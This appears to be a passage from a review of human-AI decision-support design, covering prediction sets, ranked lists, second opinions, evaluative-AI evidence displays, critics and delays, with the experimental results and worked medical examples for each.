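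*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) compared lenient sets with a single recommendation, which Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did not do. Its experiments had 120 participants. They found the sets more useful than the AI's top answer alone and trusted them more, but were about equally accurate with either. Sets could also become too large to be useful, so the researchers proposed leaving the hardest cases to people without showing any set.

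This evidence is weak because the experimenters chose the images by hand. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that some of these images highlighted cases where the AI's top answer was wrong. A set has an advantage in those cases, since the single answer can only mislead. The selection also undermines the stated coverage, because the images were not typical of those used for calibration.

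Cresswell and colleagues ran their own randomised experiment with 450 online participants, 50 in each of nine groups. Participants identified an object in a photograph that flashed up for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, one group had no AI, one saw the AI's three most likely answers, and one saw a prediction set with about the same coverage. The lists and sets were unranked, and participants were free to choose any other answer. The main figures for the AI and for participants' use of it were:

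| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's top answer was correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| List of three contained the truth | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Prediction set contained the truth | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average number of options in the set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Participants chose from the list of three | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Participants chose from the set | 95% | 92% | 99% |

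People given prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people given lists of three on every task, and significantly more accurate than people without AI. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for people given lists. Sets made people significantly faster at classifying names but didn't consistently save time across tasks.

The size of the sets mattered. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient method that produced an average of 2.77 options instead of 2.49. Accuracy was 56.9%, and the advantage over lists of three shrank by more than half. With sets of the same size, people did about equally well in both versions, but the less efficient method produced fewer sets with one option.

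The sets helped most when they contained a single option, so much of the benefit came from cases in which the set was the same as an ordinary recommendation. The experiment had no group that always saw only the AI's top answer, so it can't show whether sets are better than recommendations. On the emotion task, someone who always chose the AI's top answer would have scored 67.2%, while people with sets scored 59.1%. The AI's top answer was also more accurate than people with sets on the name task, but on the photographs, even people without AI did better than the AI's top answer.

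Participants also chose answers outside the sets about as often as the sets omitted the correct answer. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying size may better communicate when people can trust them. But matching the overall rate doesn't mean that participants rejected the right sets. If they had rejected 5% of the photograph sets at random, about 94% of those sets would have contained the correct answer. Participants had also read the coverage figure on their screens, so they may have tried to match it.

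That figure could mislead. On the emotion task, the screen showed a 92% probability that the answer was among the options, however many there were. That probability is an average, and Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not hold for large sets. When a person sees five options, the true probability may be much lower.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang and colleagues compared prediction sets with a single answer and with a fixed-length list. On easy images, people shown prediction sets were no more accurate than people shown the other displays, and sometimes less accurate. Sets had some advantage on images unlike those the AI was trained on, especially when the sets were small. One would expect this if a single answer is hard to improve on when it is usually right. Designers therefore need to know how often the AI will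 encounter unfamiliar cases before they choose a format.

### Using a set to choose the expert

Some researchers use prediction sets to decide who should judge a case. In Bary and colleagues' method, the system accepts the AI's answer if the set has one label. Otherwise it sends the case to the expert who has been best at telling the labels in the set apart. If the set contains mole and melanoma, for instance, the system picks the doctor who most rarely confuses those two, even if she is poor at recognising keratoses.

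In simulations, this method needed up to 91% fewer expert-labelled examples than methods that train a model to hand cases over to experts. One data set used answers that people had given about everyday images without seeing the model's set of options, and the other used simulated experts for skin lesions, so the results don't show how doctors would respond to such a system. But a hospital could use the set to choose a doctor for each case without showing it to her, and her judgment on that case would remain independent.

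Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, also use a set to choose experts, but their method excludes anyone whose first answer is outside it. The remaining experts then choose from the set, and the system combines their answers, typically by majority vote. This raised accuracy in simulations based on real human answers. However, if the set omits the correct answer, the method excludes the experts who had chosen it. The final vote could then look unanimous because nobody who disagreed with the AI took part.

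### When the first item acts as the recommendation

A ranked list can anchor people almost as strongly as a single answer. A doctor who sees "1. Mole, 2. Melanoma, 3. Keratosis" may read the first item as the program's diagnosis and accept it without considering the others.

Evidence for such an effect comes from fingerprint examiners, who search databases that return a list of possible matches. In a 2012 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues slipped 3,680 lists of 15 prints each into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the true match. The position affected how often examiners wrongly ruled out the match or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to declare a false match near the top of a list, even when the true match was further down.

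This is stronger evidence than most laboratory results because the examiners were doing their usual job. But the researchers had rearranged the lists, so the order was less informative than the examiners had reason to believe. In ordinary work the best candidate usually comes first, so spending more time on the top of the list may be sensible. The examiners' mistake was letting a print's position affect their judgment of the print itself, which looks the same anywhere on the list.

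A program can remove this effect by shuffling the options or listing them alphabetically. Participants in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, for example, saw neither the AI's ranking nor its probabilities. Without that information, though, the doctor doesn't learn that the program gave a mole more than twice the probability of melanoma. If she can't tell the two apart herself, choosing at random between them would be worse than following the ranking. One compromise is to show an unranked set first, then reveal the probabilities after she has chosen and let her revise her choice. No experiment described here tested that sequence.

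### Padded lists

A list can also amount to a single recommendation when one option is far more probable than the others. In the clear case from the earlier example, the program gives a mole a probability of 0.92. If it must show three options, it adds melanoma at 0.05 and a keratosis at 0.02. The doctor will soon learn to ignore the second and third options, and she may keep ignoring them in the doubtful case, where they matter.

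How much the extra options add depends on the task. In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, the AI's top answer on the name task was right 91.1% of the time, and one of its top three was right 98.3% of the time. The second and third options together therefore supplied the right answer in only 7.2% of cases, compared with 27.2% on the emotion task. A hospital could make the same calculation for each position in a list before deciding how many options to show.

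Padding the list can do harm even if the doctor reads every line. Listing melanoma at a probability of 0.05 might prompt a biopsy that she would not otherwise have thought necessary and the program would not have recommended. If the probability is accurate and the biopsy is minor, doing it may be a good decision. But if the program listed melanoma only to fill a space, the doctor cannot tell that it deserves less attention than an option included because the evidence supported it.

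### Sets that leave out the truth

A set with 95% coverage omits the correct diagnosis in one case in 20, and nothing on the screen identifies that case. A doctor given a single wrong recommendation is left to think of alternatives herself, but a set suggests that someone has already considered the alternatives and ruled them out. She may search less widely when shown two diagnoses than when shown a single answer she distrusts, although none of these experiments measured this.

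The omitted labels also tend to be rare, like the plants mentioned earlier. Ding and colleagues found that guaranteeing coverage for every species separately made the sets extremely large in image collections of 1,081 and 8,142 species. One of their remedies is to divide the AI's probability for each label by how common the label is, so a rare label can enter the set with a lower probability.

This has a drawback for the skin program. Suppose 70% of spots are moles, 20% are keratoses, and melanoma and basal cell carcinoma account for 5% each. The adjusted scores are then:

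| | Probability | Share of all cases | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Melanoma | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| Keratosis | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

With a threshold of 1, the set would contain both cancers but not the most likely diagnosis, the mole. This could be useful as a lenient list of things to rule out, but a strict set would force the doctor to diagnose cancer in a patient who probably doesn't have it. A designer therefore has to decide whether the set lists likely answers or dangerous ones, and tell the doctor which.

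Cresswell and colleagues also found that AI help could make people less accurate in categories where the AI was weak. The AI was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones in the photographs, and people given its sets tended to do worse on these than people without AI. The sets were lenient, but being free to ignore them did not fully protect participants.

### Second opinions

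Showing answers from several programs can reveal disagreement that a doctor wouldn't see with only one. If one program diagnoses a mole and another melanoma, she knows that at least one is wrong, which gives her a reason to look again. If both diagnose a mole, she may become more confident than she should be.

In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin tested second opinions in three randomised experiments. When participants always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation, they accepted fewer wrong recommendations but rejected more right ones, whether the opinion came from another person or another AI. When participants could decide when to ask a peer, they sometimes accepted fewer wrong recommendations without a matching rise in rejections of right ones. This suggests that people can sometimes tell when they need a second opinion.

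*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports a 2026 experiment on numerical forecasts in which a second AI adviser seems to have taken influence from the first AI and not from the participants. The participants were 69 students who played city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications for a grant. When they saw forecasts from both a company's AI and a personal AI, they gave the company's AI a weight of 0.37, the personal AI 0.28 and their own first forecast 0.35. When they saw only the company's AI forecast, the same pooled calculation gives it a weight of 0.65 and their own forecast 0.35 again.

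The comparison is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the weight of 0.65 runs from 0.42 to 0.79, and because participants saw the formats in a fixed order and made different forecasts with each. The researchers had also written the advice in advance. When participants saw only the personal AI's forecast, they gave their own judgment a weight of 0.45, so by that comparison the additional adviser did reduce that weight.

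Whether keeping a third of the weight is sensible depends on how similar the advisers are. In the earlier example, the pathologist had an error of 10 and the AI an error of 6. If their errors are unrelated, she should give her own estimate a weight of 0.26. Adding a second AI of the same quality, with errors unrelated to the first one's, lowers that weight to 0.15. If the two AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the weight falls only to 0.24, because the second AI adds almost no new information. Two programs trained on similar data could easily be that alike, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right.

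A company that expects people to seek a second opinion also has a reason to distort its own AI's advice. Suppose the true figure is 500 and the company knows that the personal AI will forecast 540. If the company's AI shows 460, someone who averages the two will be exactly right. In the 2026 experiment, the average error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had to know the true figure to make the adjustment, and a real company would not know it.

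The trick would also mislead the many people who would see only the company's forecast. When participants had to type a four-character code to reveal the personal AI's forecast, they did so in 51% of rounds. When the code had ten characters and they had eight seconds to type it, the rate fell to 20%. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw the personal AI's forecast in any round that required a code.

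### Lists and overrides in law

In the United States, the choice between one answer and a list can determine whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, doctors must be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the mammogram and skin programs would be devices whatever format they used. The format matters mainly for software that works from records, symptoms or similar information.

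In guidance from September 2022, the FDA interpreted the exemption as covering software that offers a list of options but not software that gives one specific output or directive, partly because it considered automation bias more likely when a user receives a single answer. This gave developers a legal reason to offer several options, but also to pad their lists. If a patient is allergic to all but one of the antibiotics that would treat her infection, adding two unsuitable drugs to the list would make the software look more like exempt software without making the doctor's judgment more independent.

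Under new guidance dated 6 January 2026, the FDA intends to exercise *enforcement discretion* if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, meaning that it does not plan to enforce the requirements for devices. This removes a reason to pad the list with extra options, but the developer has to make the initial judgment about whether other options are appropriate. The AI's confidence isn't enough to decide this, since a biopsy may still be a reasonable option even if the program is 92% sure that a spot is a mole.

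Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The Act doesn't prescribe a format, so a developer could meet these requirements with a single recommendation, a list or a set. However, a strict set, which prevents users from choosing anything outside it, would be hard to reconcile with the ability to override the output, even if it made doctors more accurate. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

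Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover. It is uncertain how much awareness of automation bias will help, since a chatbot's errors still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy.

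## Giving evidence or criticism instead of a recommendation

A list of possible diagnoses tells a doctor what to consider but gives her no reasons for choosing among them. A program could instead supply reasons and leave the diagnosis to her. There are two main designs:

- An *evidence display* shows the evidence for and against each option and names no winner.
- A *critic* shows nothing until the user proposes an answer, then points out problems with it.

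In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, a framework in which the user decides which options to examine and the program supplies evidence for and against each. He compares two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to decide and then defends that choice. Prudence asks what you propose, then gives evidence for and against it and any alternative you suggest. Miller intends this approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions that are infrequent enough for people to have time to explore them, and he accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale.

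### One patient, three interfaces

Suppose a doctor examines a dark spot that is either a mole or a melanoma, and 5% of such spots are melanomas. A program detects three features. To show how strongly each one counts, it can calculate the *weight of evidence*:

weight of evidence = log (share of melanomas with the feature / share of moles with the feature)

With logarithms to base 2, a weight of +1 means that the feature is twice as common in melanomas, and −1 that it is half as common. The following figures are illustrative:

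| Feature | Melanomas | Moles | Weight for melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular edge | 60% | 15% | +2 |
| Recent change in colour | 50% | 25% | +1 |
| Small diameter | 20% | 80% | −2 |

The weights add up to +1, so together the features double the odds of melanoma, from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19. The probability is then about 10%. The three interfaces would present this patient differently:

| Interface | What the doctor sees |
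|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Mole, 90%", with the small diameter as the explanation |
| Evidence display | All three features, with their weights for and against melanoma |
| Critic | Nothing until she enters "mole, no biopsy", then the irregular edge and the change in colour |

With the recommendation, the doctor might read "mole" and stop looking. With the evidence display, she has to weigh the features herself, but she could easily overestimate the risk, since two of the three point to melanoma and the screen doesn't show how rare melanoma is. The critic shows only the evidence against her proposal, so if she had entered "biopsy", it would have shown her the small diameter instead.

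### Early critics in medicine and aviation

Programs that critique users' decisions are much older than chatbots. In the early 1980s, researchers at Yale built ATTENDING, which asked anaesthetists for their plan for a patient and then commented on its risks and alternatives. Around the same time, Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, which recommended cancer treatments, to critique doctors' plans instead, partly because doctors disliked having to override the program over small differences.

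Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists that supports this approach. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. An AI critic could prompt people to look for such evidence when they wouldn't do so themselves.

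Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied a similar choice in aviation. Thirty airline pilots revised flight plans using different versions of a planning program. In one version, pilots sketched their own routes and the program calculated the consequences. Other versions could also find a route, either automatically at the start or after the pilot specified requirements for it. Early automatic suggestions affected which plans the pilots chose, which is evidence against showing a recommendation first. The study did not test criticism, because the sketching version showed the consequences of a pilot's route without arguing against it.

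### Explanations without a recommendation

A simpler design shows the explanation for a recommendation but not the recommendation itself. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* by asking participants which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Participants saw a fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and had to work out the answer from it.

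For each fact, participants answered one question before receiving help, one with help and one afterwards without it. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved, so someone who went from 50% correct to 75% scored 0.5. They tested three designs in separate experiments, each time comparing the design with simply telling people whether they were right:

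| Design | Learning with AI help | Learning when told only "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with explanation | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Estimate-first, then recommendation with explanation | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three designs improved people's answers while the help was available, but only the explanation by itself led to significantly more learning. A replication supported this result. It is surprising that the estimate-first design didn't significantly increase learning, because one might expect answering first to make people more curious about the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that participants may have accepted or rejected the recommended answer without absorbing the reason for it.

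The experiments don't show whether hiding the answer protects people from bad advice, because the simulated AI was always correct. They measured learning only within a short session. The explanations were also close to recommendations. If only one meal contains avocado, for example, a fact about avocados almost reveals the answer. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanations than others did (0.388 versus 0.255).

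### Tests of evaluative AI

In an experiment that Miller helped to run, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 online participants whether each of 12 houses would have a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of the house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's recommendation and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights without the recommendation, and a third saw the weights for all three prices. The researchers chose houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. The results were:

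| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |

People who saw evidence for every price agreed with the AI 22 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With a recommendation, the difference was only 8 points. The evidence display seems to have helped people tell good predictions from bad ones, rather than just making them agree less. It didn't take significantly longer to use.

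The display also led people to reject more of the AI's correct predictions. Compared with the recommendation, it lowered agreement by 20.6 points when the AI was wrong and by 6.6 points when it was right. If everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had then picked the right price, the display would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time (6.6/(6.6 + 20.6)). The real threshold must be higher, because some of these people would have picked the other wrong price.

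The results in the middle column of the table seem to conflict with the meal experiment, in which an explanation without a recommendation worked well. Le and colleagues suggest that their participants struggled to tell which price the evidence referred to, whereas the link between avocados and fat was obvious. Withholding a recommendation may therefore help only if people can still work out what the explanation implies.

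Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In his preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany each estimated how likely it was that four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. He scored the estimates by their average squared error, so that lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25:

| Help from the AI | Error score | Seconds per estimate |
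|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error could be due to chance, and with only four estimates per person, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. All three groups that had evidence took longer than people given only a recommendation, and these differences were statistically significant. The buttons, one for evidence in favour and one for evidence against, were meant to give people the control that Miller recommends, but only 63% of the group that had them opened the evidence in every round.

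When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the individuals' characteristics, and those with the buttons mentioned 1.6. He sees this as a possible sign that people relied on the AI for some of their thinking, even though it gave no recommendation. But participants with the buttons may simply have described the AI's evidence in general terms instead of listing characteristics.

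Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect that accuracy might not reveal. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers separated people's ability to tell real themes from false ones, called *sensitivity*, from the amount of evidence they required before accepting a theme, called the *criterion*:

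sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. A criterion above 0 means people tend to say no. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what accompanied them. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. People given only the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation.

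The shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, may have been an improvement. Without AI, the criterion was about 1.16, which is very cautious. If sensitivity were 1, people with that criterion would accept only 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.19 would raise these figures to 32% and 7%. If real and false themes were equally common, accuracy would rise from 60% to 62%. The same shift might be harmful in a criminal investigation, where a false match could put an innocent person under suspicion. The evidence that the designs differ is also weaker than it looks, because the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

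### The dispute over explanations

Researchers disagree about whether explanations reduce overreliance. Miller cites experiments in which explanations didn't reduce it, and some in which they increased it. People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and an explanation of a wrong answer gives them reasons to believe that answer.

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. Across five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for a correct answer all affected overreliance. On this account, many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because they didn't make the AI's answer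 much easier to check.

Suppose a user solves mazes with help from an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, and each mistake costs her 50 cents. Catching every mistake would save her an average of 10 cents per maze. If solving a maze herself takes effort that she values at 20 cents, she will accept the AI's answer unchecked. If an explanation lets her check the answer with 5 cents' worth of effort, checking becomes worthwhile. If the explanation is so complicated that checking takes 15 cents' worth of effort, she will ignore it.

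Differences in how hard the AI's answer is to check could explain some of the conflicting results. A highlighted path through a maze lets people see at a glance whether the AI's route hits a wall. But a list of features that made a house look expensive doesn't reveal the house's price, even to a careful reader. Checking also takes some people more effort than others, which may be why false marks on brain scans misled the least experienced radiologists most.

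People seem willing to check evidence that can settle a question. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 participants assessed factual claims with an AI's help and could open two source documents for each claim. Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used the AI's prediction about 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made little difference to these rates, perhaps because the documents already gave people a way to check.

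Another proposal is to leave gaps in the explanation so users have to complete the reasoning themselves. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested such *partial explanations* in two studies with 264 and 210 participants. Partial explanations did better than the baseline but no better than full ones. The gaps may have encouraged some thought, but they also removed information that would have helped users check the answer.

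### Assistants that question the user

A program can also show users questions without supplying evidence. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of cognitive forcing with 214 people who reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

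People who identified assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered a failed step missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The abstract's claim that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret because it reversed two of the raw findings. In this analysis, the assumptions exercise was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than in the control group, and plans with errors were associated with higher odds than plans without them. Both reversals would make sense if Ghosh and colleagues had accidentally modeled the odds of inaccurate feedback. In that case, the analysis would support the assumptions exercise,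 but they don't report such a mistake.

Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful for giving feedback, but it did not significantly reduce the number of errors they missed. Designers therefore can't rely on users' opinions to choose between prompts.

Questions may also be less persuasive than direct advice. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants evaluated information, received AI advice in one of several styles and could then change their answers. They did so 79.8% of the time after directive advice and 62.8% of the time after *Socratic questioning*, which used probing questions to make them examine their reasoning. The paper suggests that people who couldn't answer the questions kept their original opinions. Socratic questioning also led participants to incorrect answers 6.7% of the time.

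*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that AI-generated reflective questions had no significant effect on how reliable people considered the system. It suggests that such questions could still reduce trust by drawing attention to flaws in the AI's logic. Lower trust would be desirable if the logic were wrong, but would otherwise lead people to reject good advice.

### Steering without a recommendation

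Someone has to decide what counts as evidence, so an evidence display isn't necessarily neutral even if it names no winner. In the melanoma example, the three features imply a probability of about 10%. Without the small diameter, the remaining evidence would imply about 30%. The probability would also rise to about 30% if the program listed "uneven outline" as a separate feature with a weight of +2, although this is practically the same observation as "irregular edge". Adding weights works only if the features provide separate information.

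The wording of the evidence can also influence the decision. In the example, an irregular edge is four times as common in melanomas as in moles. But moles are so much more common than melanomas that about five in six spots with an irregular edge are moles. Both are true, but the first makes a biopsy seem urgent and the second makes it seem unnecessary. The order of the evidence could have a similar effect, as it did when shoppers saw an AI summary before the reviews.

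Users may also be able to work out the hidden recommendation. The three price categories in the house experiment were equally common in the AI's data, so the price with the highest total weight of evidence was also the AI's prediction. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Le and colleagues report that every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Removing the recommendation doesn't help if misleading evidence leaves only one plausible choice.

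Miller's own example steers the doctor somewhat. It shows seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion and highlights the three that the program rates as likely. The highlighted three resemble a prediction set, and a doctor may never examine the evidence for the other four.

A critic can steer even more directly, because when there are only two options, criticising one amounts to recommending the other. With more options, a critic need not name a replacement, but it can still lead someone to abandon a correct answer. Suppose a program criticises 70% of a doctor's wrong diagnoses and 10% of her right ones. The table shows the results for 100 cases in two scenarios. In the first, she gives in to half of all criticisms, whether or not they are valid. In the second, she can partly tell them apart, and gives in to 80% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones. Both scenarios assume that giving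 in to a valid criticism always leads her to the right diagnosis.

| | Doctor who is right 80% of the time | Doctor who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Valid criticisms | 14 | 3.5 |
| Mistaken criticisms | 8 | 9.5 |
| Accuracy if she gives in to half of all criticisms | 83% | 92% |
| Accuracy if she can partly tell them apart | 90% | 96% |

If neither doctor can tell valid criticisms from mistaken ones, the same critic helps the weaker doctor and harms the stronger one. Most of the criticisms the stronger doctor receives are mistaken, for the same reason that most safety-net alerts are false. A stricter threshold could help here too, or the hospital could limit the critic to criticisms a doctor can verify. She can quickly check a warning that her patient is allergic to the drug she has chosen, but not a claim that the spot resembles melanomas in the program's data.

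## Delays, effort and choosing which cases get a safeguard

Unlike a critic, a delay doesn't require good evidence against the user's plan. A program can hold back its answer for a while, or show it immediately but stop a doctor from confirming it until a timer runs out. While the answer is hidden, she can form an independent judgment, as in an estimate-first workflow, though she doesn't have to. Once she has seen the answer, extra time only gives her a chance to move her judgment away from it.

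Both kinds of delay take time even when the AI is right. A hospital may therefore want to choose which cases get a *safeguard*, meaning any added step that protects the user's judgment, such as a pause or a required first estimate.

### Slow answers

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, had people do simple visual recognition tasks with advice from algorithms that responded at different speeds. When the algorithms responded more slowly, participants followed the good ones more and the bad ones somewhat less. The wait seems to have helped them tell good algorithms from bad, since general distrust would have made them follow both less. In interviews, participants said they used the time to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

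A delay can also change how people judge an answer without making them think about the case. Efendić and colleagues (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human...*, found that people took slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and algorithms. But participants thought prediction was easy for an algorithm, so the apparent effort didn't make its predictions seem better, and they trusted slow algorithms less.

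Chatbot users may react differently. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants received answers from the same model after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds and rated the 9-second answers highest. Some took the delay as a sign that the system was deliberating, but at 20 seconds some lost patience or suspected a connection problem. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes two views in earlier research, that speed suggests competence and that slowness suggests careful thought. A designer therefore can't assume that a delay will make users more sceptical. A doctor who believes that a slow answer is a considered one may be more likely to follow it, even when it is wrong.

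### Extra time with the answer on screen

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model anchoring as giving the AI's answer too much weight when combining it with other evidence. For a yes-or-no question, their model is

final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A rational person has all three exponents equal to 1. An anchored person has β above 1, and someone who clings to an initial belief has γ above 1.

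Suppose a teacher is predicting whether a student will fail a class, and starts by thinking both outcomes equally likely. The student's file favours failure by 3 to 1. The AI predicts a pass and is right two times in three, so its answer favours a pass by 2 to 1. The odds of failure are then 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, a probability of 60%, so she should predict failure. If β is 2, the AI's answer counts as 4 to 1, the probability of failure drops to 43%, and she agrees with the AI.

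One theory of anchoring is that people start from the value they saw and adjust until they reach a plausible answer. Adjusting takes effort, so they stop too early, especially when short of time. Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time helps by having 47 people from Mechanical Turk predict whether students would pass a class, based on ten facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, participants judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine, and couldn't move on early. In two cases per block, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction.

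Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time at either time limit, so extra time didn't just make them more likely to disagree in general. But with 47 participants and two reversed predictions per block, the 48% and 67% figures are each based on only 94 answers.

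The experiment also had no group that worked without AI under the same time limits. Extra time may have helped participants read ten facts about a student, whether or not they were anchored. Participants could also agree with a wrong prediction without being anchored. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate, although only 58% of the predictions they saw in the test were correct. If the teacher in the example believed the 85% figure, the AI's answer would favour a pass by 5.7 to 1, and she should agree with it even if she had no bias.

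In a post on a statistics blog, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman asks how much researchers learn when they find that forcing people to think improves decisions. If an interruption alone improves decisions, people may not have been paying attention before it. A pause could therefore help an online worker who clicks quickly through a paid task but not a radiologist who is already concentrating.

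Hullman suggests that the effect of a simple interruption is most useful as a baseline for more complicated designs. For example, people took about 15 seconds longer with Kornowicz's evidence display than with a recommendation, so a test of such a display could include a group that sees only the recommendation and has to wait 15 seconds. If the display reduced overreliance by 20 percentage points and the wait reduced it by 15 points, the evidence would account for 5 points.

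### Why a safeguard on every case can lower accuracy

The forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested seemed to make people reject some of the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones, so these designs would raise accuracy only if the AI made enough mistakes. Because of this trade-off, it can be better to apply a safeguard only in selected cases.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an AI is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases. A safeguard leads users to correct an additional 15% of its wrong answers, but also to replace an additional 2% of its right answers with wrong ones. It takes 30 seconds per case. A hospital could apply it to every case, or only to the 200 in which the AI is least certain, which include 60 of the 80 errors:

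| | All 1,000 cases | 200 uncertain cases | Other 800 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Correct answers gained | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answers lost | 18 | 3 | 16 |
| Net change | −6 | +6 | −13 |
| Added time | 8.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 6.7 hours |

Using the safeguard on every case takes a full working day and leaves six more patients with a wrong answer than using no safeguard, while using it only on the uncertain cases leaves six fewer. By the same calculation as for the forcing designs, the safeguard raises accuracy only where the AI is wrong more than 0.02/(0.15 + 0.02), or about 12%, of the time. The AI is wrong in 8% of all cases, 30% of the uncertain ones and 2.5% of the others.

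The calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the AI's uncertainty identifies its errors. If the AI were no more likely to be wrong when uncertain, the 200 cases would contain only 16 errors, and the safeguard would gain about 2 correct answers and lose about 4. Even if the assumption holds, the 20 errors that the AI makes with confidence get no safeguard. These may be the most dangerous, since an AI can be confident about a type of case it has never seen.

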